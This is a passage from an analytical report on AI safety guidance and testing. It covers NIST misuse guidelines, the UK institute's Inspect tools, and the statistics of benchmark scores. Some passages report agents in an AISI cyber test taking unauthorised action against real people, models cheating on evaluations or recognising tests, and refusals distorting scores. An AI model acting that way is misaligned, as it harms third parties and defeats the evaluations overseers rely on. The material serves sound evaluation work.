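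CDT and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, objected to the first draft's focus on technical experts. They argued that misuse depends on people and circumstances as well as on the model. Sexual deepfakes, for example, disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, and automatic filters can remove harmless images of LGBTQ+ people. A developer that ignores discrimination may therefore build a safeguard that harms the people it is supposed to protect. The two organizations wanted companies to consult social scientists, public health experts and the groups most at risk, and to explain how they set their risk tolerance.

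NIST responded to the complaint about bias mainly by removing the word "bias" from the list of exclusions. CDT nevertheless called the second draft "a marked improvement", and welcomed the advice for other organisations and the fuller guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. It asked again for independent experts, because employees have a strong interest in the outcome of a risk assessment. It also wanted NIST to recommend ways to monitor for misuse without exposing individual users' conversations.

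Industry groups wanted more flexibility. SIIA, an American software trade association, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" if nobody yet knew how to carry them out, and to take account of how open a model is. In a footnote to the second draft, NIST conceded that the state of the science may prevent some objectives from being fully met. The draft also covers open models in more depth. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours stronger safety rules, also welcomed several changes. Commenters with quite different aims thus each got something they had asked for.

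The softer wording on release is harder to trace. NIST listed five main updates, including the new appendices and the emphasis on marginal risk, but not the removal of "canceled" or of the rule to release a model only when the risk is adequately managed. These two removals matter more than most of the listed updates because they affect what a company should do when its safeguards are not good enough. NIST made them before the change of president, so the new administration was not responsible.

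### Where other guidelines agree

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) covers a much wider range of risks in less depth. It describes 12 risks, including invented answers, loss of privacy, harmful bias, copyright infringement and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Profile suggests about 200 actions under the four functions of the Risk Management Framework. One action is to plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, but here too the organisation decides what is unacceptable. The misuse guideline refers readers to the Profile for risks outside its own scope.

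The British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023, just before its AI safety summit. The paper sets out nine practices for frontier AI companies, including testing, security, reporting on models and checks on training data. It also describes "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which abilities would require which safeguards, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The GovAI researchers later wanted something similar from NIST.

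Japan's institute published two guides in September 2024, one on what to evaluate and one on red teaming. They are more useful to a company that builds a product on somebody else's language model. A bank with a customer service chatbot, for example, could use both without considering risks such as nerve agents. The evaluation guide has ten headings, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness. The red-teaming guide covers how to plan and carry out an attack on the product, then report and fix the faults.

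All of these documents recommend testing before release and having people attack the system to find its weaknesses. The misuse guideline and the British paper also both recommend protecting model weights, monitoring for misuse, giving outsiders a way to report flaws, and publishing information about models. They mostly agree on how to gather evidence.

Sources disagree more about what should follow from the evidence. The British paper includes thresholds set in advance, while NIST removed them from its draft. Advice on open models also varies. SIIA wanted the guidance to fit different degrees of openness, while Schuett and colleagues thought developers should not release the weights of a model more capable than all existing ones. In its draft, NIST asks developers to consider that they can't undo such a release, but leaves the choice to them.

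Government guidance on what companies should report has also changed. Schuett and colleagues asked NIST to recommend that developers report certain risks directly to the government, but the practice on reporting misuse in NIST's second draft mentions only incident databases and other developers as examples. The October 2026 incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include notifying the government as one of ten steps.

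### Do guidelines only record what leading companies already do?

If the guidelines recommend what frontier companies already do, those companies have little reason to change when one comes out. One way to test whether they do is to compare when a practice first appeared at a company with when it first appeared in government guidance.

Capability thresholds started with a company, Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The British paper followed on 27 October. By the time NIST wrote its first draft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, also had policies, and NIST cited all four policies as examples for threat profiles.

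The practice of publishing safety test results also began with companies. In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how outside experts had tested the model for dangerous abilities before its release. The White House included public reporting in the voluntary commitments it negotiated with AI companies that July, and the British paper recommended it in October. NIST's first draft cites the GPT-4 system card as an example of how to share results.

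A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Software companies had long made such promises to people who report ordinary security bugs. For research on the misuse of AI models, NIST cites no company, only a March 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and other researchers. NIST's first draft recommended the practice four months later. Some developer may have offered such protection earlier, but NIST was not copying a well-known company policy.

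The objection is therefore right about two of the three practices, including the most important one. NIST's first draft also bases some of its advice on what companies were already doing. Its section on monitoring cites safety policies in which Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon described their own practices, at the British government's request, for the 2023 summit. The UK institute said in an October 2026 post on technical best practice that it plans to develop the practices with industry, which suggests that companies will continue to supply much of the content.

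Whatever the origin of individual practices, SIIA's request for an "aspirational" label is evidence that the guideline as a whole goes beyond current behaviour. A trade association would hardly need to ask for that label if its members were already doing everything in the draft. The more demanding items include comparing earlier risk forecasts with what happened after release, and running laboratory uplift studies long enough for participants to learn from failed attempts.

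The usual reply to the objection is that writing a practice down spreads it to slower companies. Schuett and colleagues expected this to matter because some developers had already adopted many of NIST's practices and others had not. At the time, three of the companies they discuss had published safety frameworks, and another 13 had signalled that they would do so by February 2025. A written standard gives those companies a model to copy and their employees and customers a text to cite.

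This is plausible, but the 13 companies are poor evidence for the effect of NIST's guideline, because they made their promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months before the first draft came out. Whether they kept it is covered by the studies that score companies' policies. The promise shows that governments can help to spread a practice by asking companies to commit to it publicly. A guideline with no signatories puts less pressure on a slow company, and the practices it spreads depend on its wording. A company could adopt the second draft of 800-1 in full, and so do more testing and keep better records, without ever setting a threshold that would stop a release.

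## Testing software and the evidence of its use

All of these guidelines tell developers to test their models, and testing at scale takes a lot of software. Before 2024 most evaluation teams wrote their own. In spring 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, the testing tool it uses for many of its own evaluations, as free software. Anyone can run it without telling the government what they are testing or what they found.

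### How Inspect works

Inspect's word for a test is a "task". According to the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a task brings together three things:

- The dataset is a table of questions, each with a target answer or some guidance for the grader.
- The solver gets an answer out of the model. It may send the question once and collect the reply, or it may run an agent that uses tools over many turns.
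- The scorer grades the answer, by comparing text or by asking a model to judge it.

Because the parts are separate, a tester can change one and keep the others. For example, a tester can put the same questions to another company's model by changing one item in a typed command. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers.

An older welcome page for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has a harmless example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to see whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question asks where Hannah will look for it, and the target answer is "pantry", since she moved it herself.

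The solver in this example prompts the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and then has the model criticise and improve it. Suppose the final answer is "Hannah will look in the pantry, because she put it there." A scorer that accepted only the word "pantry" would mark this wrong, so the example uses a model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target. This answer does, so it is marked correct. If the tested model gets 83 out of 100 such questions right, its accuracy is 0.83.

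By default, the model under test grades its own answers, though the tester can name another grader. Self-grading probably does little harm when the target answer is one word, but it is a greater concern when the grader has only loose guidance.

Inspect logs every run, even one that crashes halfway. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* lists the contents, which include the model, the settings, the amount of text processed, and every question, answer and score. Suppose a colleague reads the log and finds that the grader rejected a correct answer. She can change the score and enter her name and reason. Inspect keeps the old score in the history and recalculates the accuracy, which rises from 0.83 to 0.84. The log lets another team see how an honest tester arrived at a result, but it doesn't prove that the test was fair, because a dishonest tester could alter the file directly.

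Tests of agents have the same three parts. In another of the institute's examples, the tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", on a Linux computer, and the model has to find it. The model chooses a command, and Inspect runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, such as 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in the answer. The commands run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from the tester's own systems.

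### What the institute built around it

Writing good test questions usually takes longer than running them. In November 2024 the UK institute released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. It now has more than 200, covering areas such as coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. One is a hacking test in a version that Google DeepMind used for its research on dangerous capabilities, so that version is now available to DeepMind's competitors.

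Inspect Scout scans transcripts of agents' work, often with the help of a language model, for problems that a test score can hide. An agent that fails 60% of its tasks may have lacked the skill, but it may also have refused, or one of its tools may have broken. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found both refusals and faults in tool use. Counting a refusal as a failure makes a model look less capable than it is, which is a serious mistake in a safety test. The institute develops these tools with Meridian Labs, founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire.

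A testing program is also only part of what a new evaluation team needs. In June 2026 the institute published a guide to the rest, which it introduced in the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The Playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- Connect manages the traffic between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the organisation can control costs and audit the calls.
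- Run gives researchers a machine, data and computing power.
- Scale covers the use of supercomputers to host the largest models with downloadable weights.

The institute wrote it for anyone from a single researcher to an organisation "building their own AISI". Frontier developers presumably have most of this already, so small evaluators and new government institutes could benefit the most.

### Transect and the problem of very long tests

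In the autumn of 2026 the institute released Transect, which builds on Scout. Agents can now work for days and delegate tasks to other agents, producing more text than anyone has time to read. Transect shows a whole run on one timeline, including the agent's activities, its use of helper agents and any human interventions, and links each entry to the original text.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, tried it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine learning paper from a brief. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (short pieces of text), 89% of them from helper agents. According to the timeline, the agent first spent a long stretch sorting out permissions and equipment, then built and tested its method, and finally wrote and reviewed. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses, which someone who read only the finished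 paper could easily have missed.

The labels, however, came from the same model that had done the research, Claude Opus 4.7. It labelled every output five times and chose the same label each time in about 82% of cases. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but the model could have made the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no human labels for comparison. They also point out that each output could have only one main label, so an idea that came up during other work might not have been counted. The finding about hypotheses is a good reason to read the transcript, but it does not yet establish anything about AI research ability.

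### How optstop saves computing

Models may answer the same question differently each time, so testers ask it repeatedly, normally deciding in advance how many times. With 200 questions and ten repeats, they run 2,000 trials, even if the result was clear after 400. The institute's optstop, which works with Inspect, can end testing earlier if the result is already clear.

After each batch of trials, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default). It stops the trials when the interval is narrower than a target the tester has set, such as five percentage points. It can do this for a single question or a group of questions, and testers can use the saved computing for parts of the test where the result is still unclear.

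A simplified calculation shows where the savings come from. For independent pass-or-fail trials, a 97% interval has a width of roughly

4.34 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the success rate and n the number of trials. To get the width down to 0.05, a model that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 360 trials, while one that succeeds half the time needs about 1,900. Out of a planned 2,000, the tester saves more than 80% in the first case and very little in the second. The real program uses a more elaborate model that allows for differences between questions. It can also stop when more trials have practically ceased to narrow the interval, so it may save a good deal on middling scores too.

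Stopping early is dangerous when success is rare. A model that fails a hacking task 300 times in a row might still succeed once in 500 attempts, and an attacker can make 500 attempts. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, which in effect turns a target of five points into a target of one.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested optstop in nine settings, with three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. Each test ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97% and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

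These are large savings, but all nine settings had about 200 questions and ten repeats, which left a lot to cut. The UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* gives the cost of long agent tests, some of which now need hundreds of millions of tokens, as a main reason for building the program. Testers can afford few repeats of such a test, and Pilditch expects smaller savings when there are fewer trials. The nine settings also never triggered the safeguard for rare successes, because even the weakest model scored about 5%; Pilditch checked it separately. A cautious tester can do what Pilditch did and let optstop report its savings for a while without stopping anything.

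### Dioptra and Project Moonshot

Suppose a company uses Dioptra, NIST's software for simulating attacks, to test a program that recognises 95 out of 100 road signs in ordinary photographs. A tester alters the photographs in ways that people barely notice, and the program then recognises 60, a drop of 35 percentage points. The developer can add a defence, repeat the attack, and see how much accuracy the defence restores. NIST offers Dioptra to users of AI systems as well as developers, so a city that wanted to buy the program could run the same test.

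Testers can also attack models with Inspect, but the UK institute mostly uses it to measure what a model can do. A high score on a test of hacking ability is a cause for concern, whereas with Dioptra the concern is a large drop in the model's performance under attack.

Singapore's Project Moonshot is for another group, companies that build products on language models. The AI Verify Foundation, which the Singaporean government set up to promote AI testing, released it in 2024. It combines benchmarks with red-teaming and has a web interface for people who don't program.

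### Who uses Inspect

Of these tools, Inspect has the clearest public evidence of use, and the best of it comes from organisations that describe what they changed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own framework. It told the UK institute that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", and it now builds all its new evaluations on it. METR, another independent evaluator of frontier models, has built its cloud testing platform on Inspect and contributes code.

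Staff at the US centre, CAISI, also use Inspect. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system they built on it, in which three models read each transcript, look for signs that the tested model cheated, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The UK institute says that other governments have also adopted Inspect and its sandboxes, but does not name those governments.

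The UK institute has also adopted an Inspect add-on built by outside developers for its own work. *Extending Inspect framework integrating weights and biases* describes the add-on, which sends Inspect results to a popular service for tracking experiments. METR was testing it as well.

The institute's June 2026 announcement names no frontier developer among Inspect's users. Some may well use it, since Allaire says he created it for governments, researchers and AI companies to work together. But companies have little reason to announce which testing software they run, and the largest have the resources to write their own. The most useful evidence would be a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) that named the Inspect task and version used to produce a result.

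Both pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* and PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai* count downloads of the code itself from the main public library of Python software.

| Trace | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have contributed code to Inspect | More than 240 | June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Downloads of Inspect since its release | 115.5 million | September 2026 | pepy.tech |
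| Downloads of Inspect in 30 days | 3.7 million | September 2026 | pepy.tech |
| Ready-made tests in Inspect Evals | More than 200 | June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Downloads of Inspect Evals in a month | About 456,000 | October 2026 | PyPI Stats |

The download figures greatly overstate how many people use the software. They include automated traffic, because many software teams have a system that reinstalls every package each time somebody changes the code. A team that does this 200 times a day adds 6,000 downloads a month. The figures also fluctuate for reasons other than the number of users. pepy.tech's breakdown by version implies about 24 million downloads in a quarter, or 8 million a month, more than twice the latest monthly figure, but the number of people who test AI models surely did not halve in that time. The 240 contributors are people rather than automated systems,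 although some may have fixed only a line or two.

The institute no longer maintains Inspect Evals, its collection of tests. According to *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, released on 23 November 2026, the London non-profit Generality Labs now maintains it and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report faults or list a test that they keep elsewhere. Requiring approval may improve the quality of the tests, but it also means that a drop in contributions would no longer show a loss of interest.

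### Adoption without a change in testing

None of this evidence shows that a developer ran a test it would otherwise have skipped. A company might have tested its models for chemical risks with its own scripts since 2023, then moved the same questions to Inspect in 2025. It would now add to the download figures, perhaps thousands of times, and its engineers might contribute code, but it would be running the same tests as before. Even if it added a new test, the download figures would not show whether anyone acted on the result.

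Apollo's switch is a real change, and Apollo gave a reason for it. But Apollo already tested models for a living, so the switch changed only how it did that work. Still, if Apollo did save months of programming, it could use the time for more or better tests. When the British and American institutes use the same software, each can also rerun the other's tests without rewriting them.

Tools probably spread faster than guidelines. An engineer can install Inspect in a minute and save work the same day, without asking a lawyer or a senior manager. She can use one part and ignore the rest. Each test that somebody else writes for Inspect makes it more useful to her, and the institute fixes problems continually, while the misuse guideline is still a draft. Using Inspect also doesn't commit a company to consider delaying a release, as following the guideline would. A company can use Inspect every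 day and still release whatever it likes, so the tool's popularity is weaker evidence of safer behaviour than a guideline's would be.

### One tool, shared mistakes

When many evaluators use one program, they can also share its faults. Suppose four teams write their own software, and each has a 5% chance of making a particular scoring error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four teams make it is 1 in 160,000. If they all use the same program, the chance is 5%. Four matching results would then look like strong confirmation, although the teams had in effect checked the scoring only once.

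Recent release notes from the UK AI Security Institute list a fix to stop agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording, and another for a function that left out some samples when it read a log. Either fault could mislead someone checking a safety test. It is unclear from the notes whether any published result was affected.

Open code helps because hundreds of people can look for such faults and one repair can serve everyone, but users have to install the repair. According to pepy.tech, the most downloaded version of Inspect was 0.3.207 when at least one team had already moved to 0.3.259. Some testers deliberately stay on an old version, despite its faults, to keep this year's scores comparable with last year's.

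Working practices can spread in the same way. In the summer of 2026, after the Playbook came out, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained. An organisation that set up its testing from the Playbook's June edition would need to make those changes too, whether or not the Playbook's advice contributed to the incident. For important results, a second team could write its own scorer or read a sample of the transcripts by hand, which takes more work but does not depend on the same code.

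## Statistical studies of how to run and report a benchmark

Inspect can give two models the same 200 questions and record every answer, but the tester still has to choose the questions and decide whether a three-point lead means one model is better. In early 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, published two documents on such decisions. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January, covers benchmark testing from planning to reporting. NIST AI 800-3, from February, is a statistical study of how much testers can conclude from a benchmark score.

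### The draft, stage by stage

The draft covers tests that a program or another AI model scores without a human judge. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST thinks such tests work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time. They work less well for matters of opinion, fast-changing subjects, and jobs that people and AI do together.

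In the first stage, the evaluator writes down which ability the test should measure and what the result is for. The evaluator might want to find out whether a company's new model is more capable at dangerous chemistry than its last one. The evaluator then picks a benchmark and notes whether it measures that ability directly or only something related to it. People worry about models giving practical help in a laboratory, which two hundred exam questions about toxic chemicals would measure only indirectly. The evaluator should also consider whether the questions could have been in the model's training data.

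The second stage is the protocol, which covers every procedure that could affect the score, from prompt wording to grading method. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which goes through the draft practice by practice, lists four design principles: comparability, external validity (how well the test conditions match real use), cost control, and getting the best performance out of the model. These principles can conflict. If both chemistry models get the same prompt, their scores are easy to compare, but the prompt may suit one better. Asking every question five times gives a steadier score but costs five times as much. The draft treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. It also gives advice on tracking results and on common bugs.

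For the third stage, analysis and reporting, NIST recommends publishing a confidence interval or standard error with each score, and considering results for single questions as well as the total. It also advises evaluators to limit their claims to what they tested. For example, they could report that a new model answered more of 200 test questions correctly, but not conclude from this that the model is more dangerous. NIST classes some of its advice as emerging practice, including releasing transcripts and measuring a model's worst behaviour instead of its average.

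NIST has not finalised the draft, but it has since released other drafts on testing. One of them, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests of whole AI systems.

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes two things that a score of 70% can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all possible questions of the same kind.

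Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on another, and the benchmark's writers could have written different questions. Only the first affects benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed, while both affect generalised accuracy.

For example, a chemistry benchmark might have n = 200 questions, each run k = 5 times, giving 1,000 answers, of which 70% are correct. The model has its own success rate on each question. The variance of those rates between questions, B, is 0.15 in this example, and the average variance within a question, W, is 0.06. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, B and W add up to 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. With B as large as 0.15, the model gets many of the questions right nearly every time and many others wrong nearly every time.

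The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error:

| What the score should describe | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 questions | √(W/nk) | ±1.5 points |
| All similar questions | √(B/n + W/nk) | ±5.6 points |
| Neither (all 1,000 answers treated as independent) | √((B + W)/nk) | ±2.8 points |

The calculation in the last row is wrong for both purposes. It overstates the uncertainty for the 200 questions because it allows for luck in choosing them, even though they are fixed. It greatly understates the uncertainty for similar questions, because five answers to one question give much less information about performance in chemistry generally than one answer to each of five questions.

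More runs would barely narrow the margin for the wider class of questions, from ±6.4 points with a single run of each question to ±5.4 with an unlimited number. Writing 600 more questions would halve the margin to ±2.8, but good questions about chemical weapons require expert authors, while extra runs require only computing time.

### What a three-point lead is worth

Suppose the company's newer model scores 73% on the same test, with about the same B and W. On these 200 questions, the margin on the difference between the two models is 1.96 × √(2W/nk), or ±2.1 points. The newer model's lead on this benchmark is therefore real, and is probably between about one and five points.

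For similar questions, the margin also depends on whether the two models struggle with the same ones. If ρ is the correlation between their success rates, the standard error of the difference is

√(2B(1 − ρ)/n + 2W/nk).

With a correlation of 0.7, the margin is ±4.7 points, so on a fresh set of chemistry questions the newer model might be nearly eight points ahead or almost two behind. Unlimited runs would only reduce the margin to ±4.2, which is still too wide to tell which model is better. About 490 questions would be enough to tell, and the existing 200 would be enough only if the correlation were above roughly 0.92.

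An evaluator who treated all the answers as independent would get ±4.0 points and wrongly conclude that the lead might be due to chance even on this benchmark. The company has shown that its newer model did better on this test, but not that the model is better at chemistry.

In *New Report*, a summary of 800-3, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after Chandrahas corrected for the 36 possible pairings. Without that correction, 36 tests at the usual 5% level would be expected to produce about two false differences even if all nine models were equally good.

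### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues also propose a different way to estimate generalised accuracy, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the probability p that model m answers question i correctly is given by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = aₘ + uᵢ, where uᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, aₘ is the model's ability, and uᵢ is how easy the question is, so a hard question has a negative uᵢ. The equation is "mixed" because it treats each model's ability as a fixed quantity to estimate and the questions as random draws from a larger supply.

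If a model gets a typical question right 80% of the time, a is about 1.39. With σ at 1.5, a question one standard deviation harder than usual lowers the log-odds to −0.11 and the success rate to 47%, a drop of 33 points. A question one standard deviation easier raises the rate to 95%, a gain of only 15 points. The drop is larger than the gain, so the model's generalised accuracy, averaged over the whole bell curve, is about 73%, compared with 80% for a typical question.

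An analyst can fit the formula to many AI models at once, using all their answers to judge how hard each question is. This extra information, together with the assumption of a bell curve, can make the estimates more precise.

Other fields have long used such models. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how defence testers use them to account for day-to-day variation in a system's performance. Some AI researchers had also adopted them before NIST did. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark based on simulated mass casualty events, asked every AI model each question nine times and analysed the answers with a mixed model. Its mixed model also allowed for a question being unusually hard for one AI model, which the simple formula above does not.

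### The simulation and the 22 models

Nobody knows a real model's true generalised accuracy, because nobody can ask it every possible question. In a simulation, researchers set the true value themselves, so they can check whether a method recovers it. Keller and colleagues ran such a simulation and found that mixed models estimated generalised accuracy correctly, with less uncertainty than methods that simply average the scores.

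They then tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods produced similar scores but intervals of different widths. For generalised accuracy, a plain average over the questions gave the widest intervals, averaging several runs per question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

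The mixed model also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels were wrong. An evaluator who used those labels to select "expert" questions would not necessarily get a harder test.

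Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why the split between B and W is useful. The tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the penguin problems, they tended to get each question consistently right or consistently wrong, so the differences lay between questions. On the logic problems, they were less consistent from one run to the next. A developer could examine the penguin questions that a model keeps getting wrong and try to find out what they have in common, but the logic task may have no such group of questions.

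The simulation and the 22-model test support the method as long as its assumptions roughly hold, and NIST itself says the gain in precision depends on a well-specified model. Both this method and the simpler ones also assume that a benchmark's questions resemble a random sample of some wider class, which is harder to defend than the bell curve. Benchmark writers tend to write the questions they can think of and can mark. If a chemistry test leaves out a whole branch of the subject, the margin of ±5.6 points does not account for that omission.

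The choice of statistical method can also affect how strong a result looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviewers of scientific papers. For the comparison between the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2, a simple paired test gave a borderline p-value of 0.046, and a mixed model gave one below 0.001. The paper attributes the difference to the mixed model's greater statistical power, which is reasonable. But an evaluator who tried both methods and published the more impressive result would mislead readers, so it is better to choose the method before seeing the results.

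Researchers are also still finding methods that need fewer trials. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (November 2026) uses a different statistical model for repeated tests of a single AI system. With five trials per task, its estimates stayed close to a reference based on 80 trials.

### What commenters wanted from 800-2

NIST did not plan to publish the comments on 800-2, so outsiders mostly know of the ones that commenters posted themselves. Two of these do much more than suggest corrections to the text.

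The Princeton researchers argued that accuracy alone is a poor description of an AI agent. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and measured four aspects of reliability:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way each time
- robustness to changes such as a reworded request
- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
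- safety, which includes how much damage its failures do

Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when an instruction was worded differently. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the newest models in the study are now a year old.

They mainly asked NIST to treat reliability as a theme of the whole document rather than an optional extra. They also made more specific requests, including one that would make sense even without those results: that repeated runs be a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of runs per question largely as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. But two agents can both score 70% on 100 tasks and fail in different ways. If one always fails the same 30 tasks, B is 0.21 and W is zero. If the other has a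 70% chance of passing each task, B is zero and W is 0.21. A company could avoid giving the first agent those 30 tasks, but it could not predict when the second would fail. A single run gives both agents about the same score, so only repeated runs can tell them apart.

The researchers also warned about mistakes in answer keys. In a simulated customer service test, some agents solved a task and were rightly confident, but looked overconfident because an error in the key marked them wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.

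Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups made the more basic objection, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), that the draft gave no explicit civil rights guidance on choosing what to measure. The Alliance had applied the draft to its own test of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas according to race, and found that the most important decisions came at this first step. Without guidance there, an evaluator could follow every later step correctly and never look for discrimination.

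The groups asked NIST to recommend testing whether AI in fields such as housing and lending answers differently when only the person's race or another protected trait changes, and whether its results are worse for some demographic groups overall. They also wanted advice on what to do when a test finds this kind of harm, and new benchmarks for these fields, because existing ones were not designed to find it. In the Alliance's own trial, staff who read the raw data found invented answers and broken prompts that automated scoring had missed.

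Better statistics cannot answer this objection, since a narrow margin of error on a chemistry score gives no information about housing. The groups are unlikely to get everything they asked for, because the White House had already told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. Explicit tests for unequal outcomes would go against that instruction.

### What ten governments could agree on

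The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the US centre with similar bodies from nine other members, met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for common ground on testing. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives the result, published in February 2026. The members agreed on eight points:

- set a clear objective before testing
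- describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- fit the model's settings to the type of test
- check the quality of the results even when money is short
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- support the results with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would disagree with any of this. The five questions that members left open are more contentious: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to do first on a small budget, which details to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

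NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, including the 800-2 draft. The American influence is even clearer in the Network's first practice document, *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026. It says that it builds on 800-2, and its sections on objectives and on running a test follow the draft's first two stages. It is for third-party evaluators, who test models built by other organisations.

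Its most specific advice is about capability elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. An evaluator should not do this search on the same questions that produce the final score. Suppose the evaluator of the chemistry model tries 20 equally good prompts, once each, on all 200 questions. Random variation between runs alone would make the highest-scoring prompt look about three points better than it is, which is as large as the lead in the earlier example.

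The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: a handful for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This makes the final score of a small benchmark less precise. If 50 of the 200 chemistry questions remain for the final test, the margin of error for similar questions grows from ±5.6 points to about ±11. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters, so an evaluator with few questions may do better to tune less and keep more questions for the final score.

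Other advice would help outsiders avoid mistakes. The company that hosts a model can affect how well it performs, so evaluators should record the host as well as the model version. They should start with a small run and compare its scores with the developer's published ones, because a large gap may mean that the host is serving a faulty copy. They should also report whether the model's safeguards were on, check an AI grader's marks against human ones, and read transcripts for cheating or signs that the model had identified the task as a test.

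According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the document does not cover building new evaluations, interpreting results, red-team testing, tests of agents, or uplift studies. Governments worried about chemical weapons or runaway agents need the last three kinds of test. The Network refers evaluators of agents to other work, including 800-2 and the Princeton group's reliability study. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next.

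Leaving out interpretation is odder, because 800-2 devotes its whole third stage to analysis and reporting. The Network tells evaluators to give confidence intervals, but in a list of common debugging problems. An evaluator could follow the document closely and get no help in deciding whether a three-point lead supports the claim that one model is better.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from Canada's institute published by the government's innovation department, ISED, proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. In another companion post, France's institute advised evaluators with little money to work out first which results would change somebody's decision. If a three-point difference would not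 change whether a company releases its chemistry model, evaluators have little reason to pay for the extra questions that could confirm it.

### Whether developers report results this way

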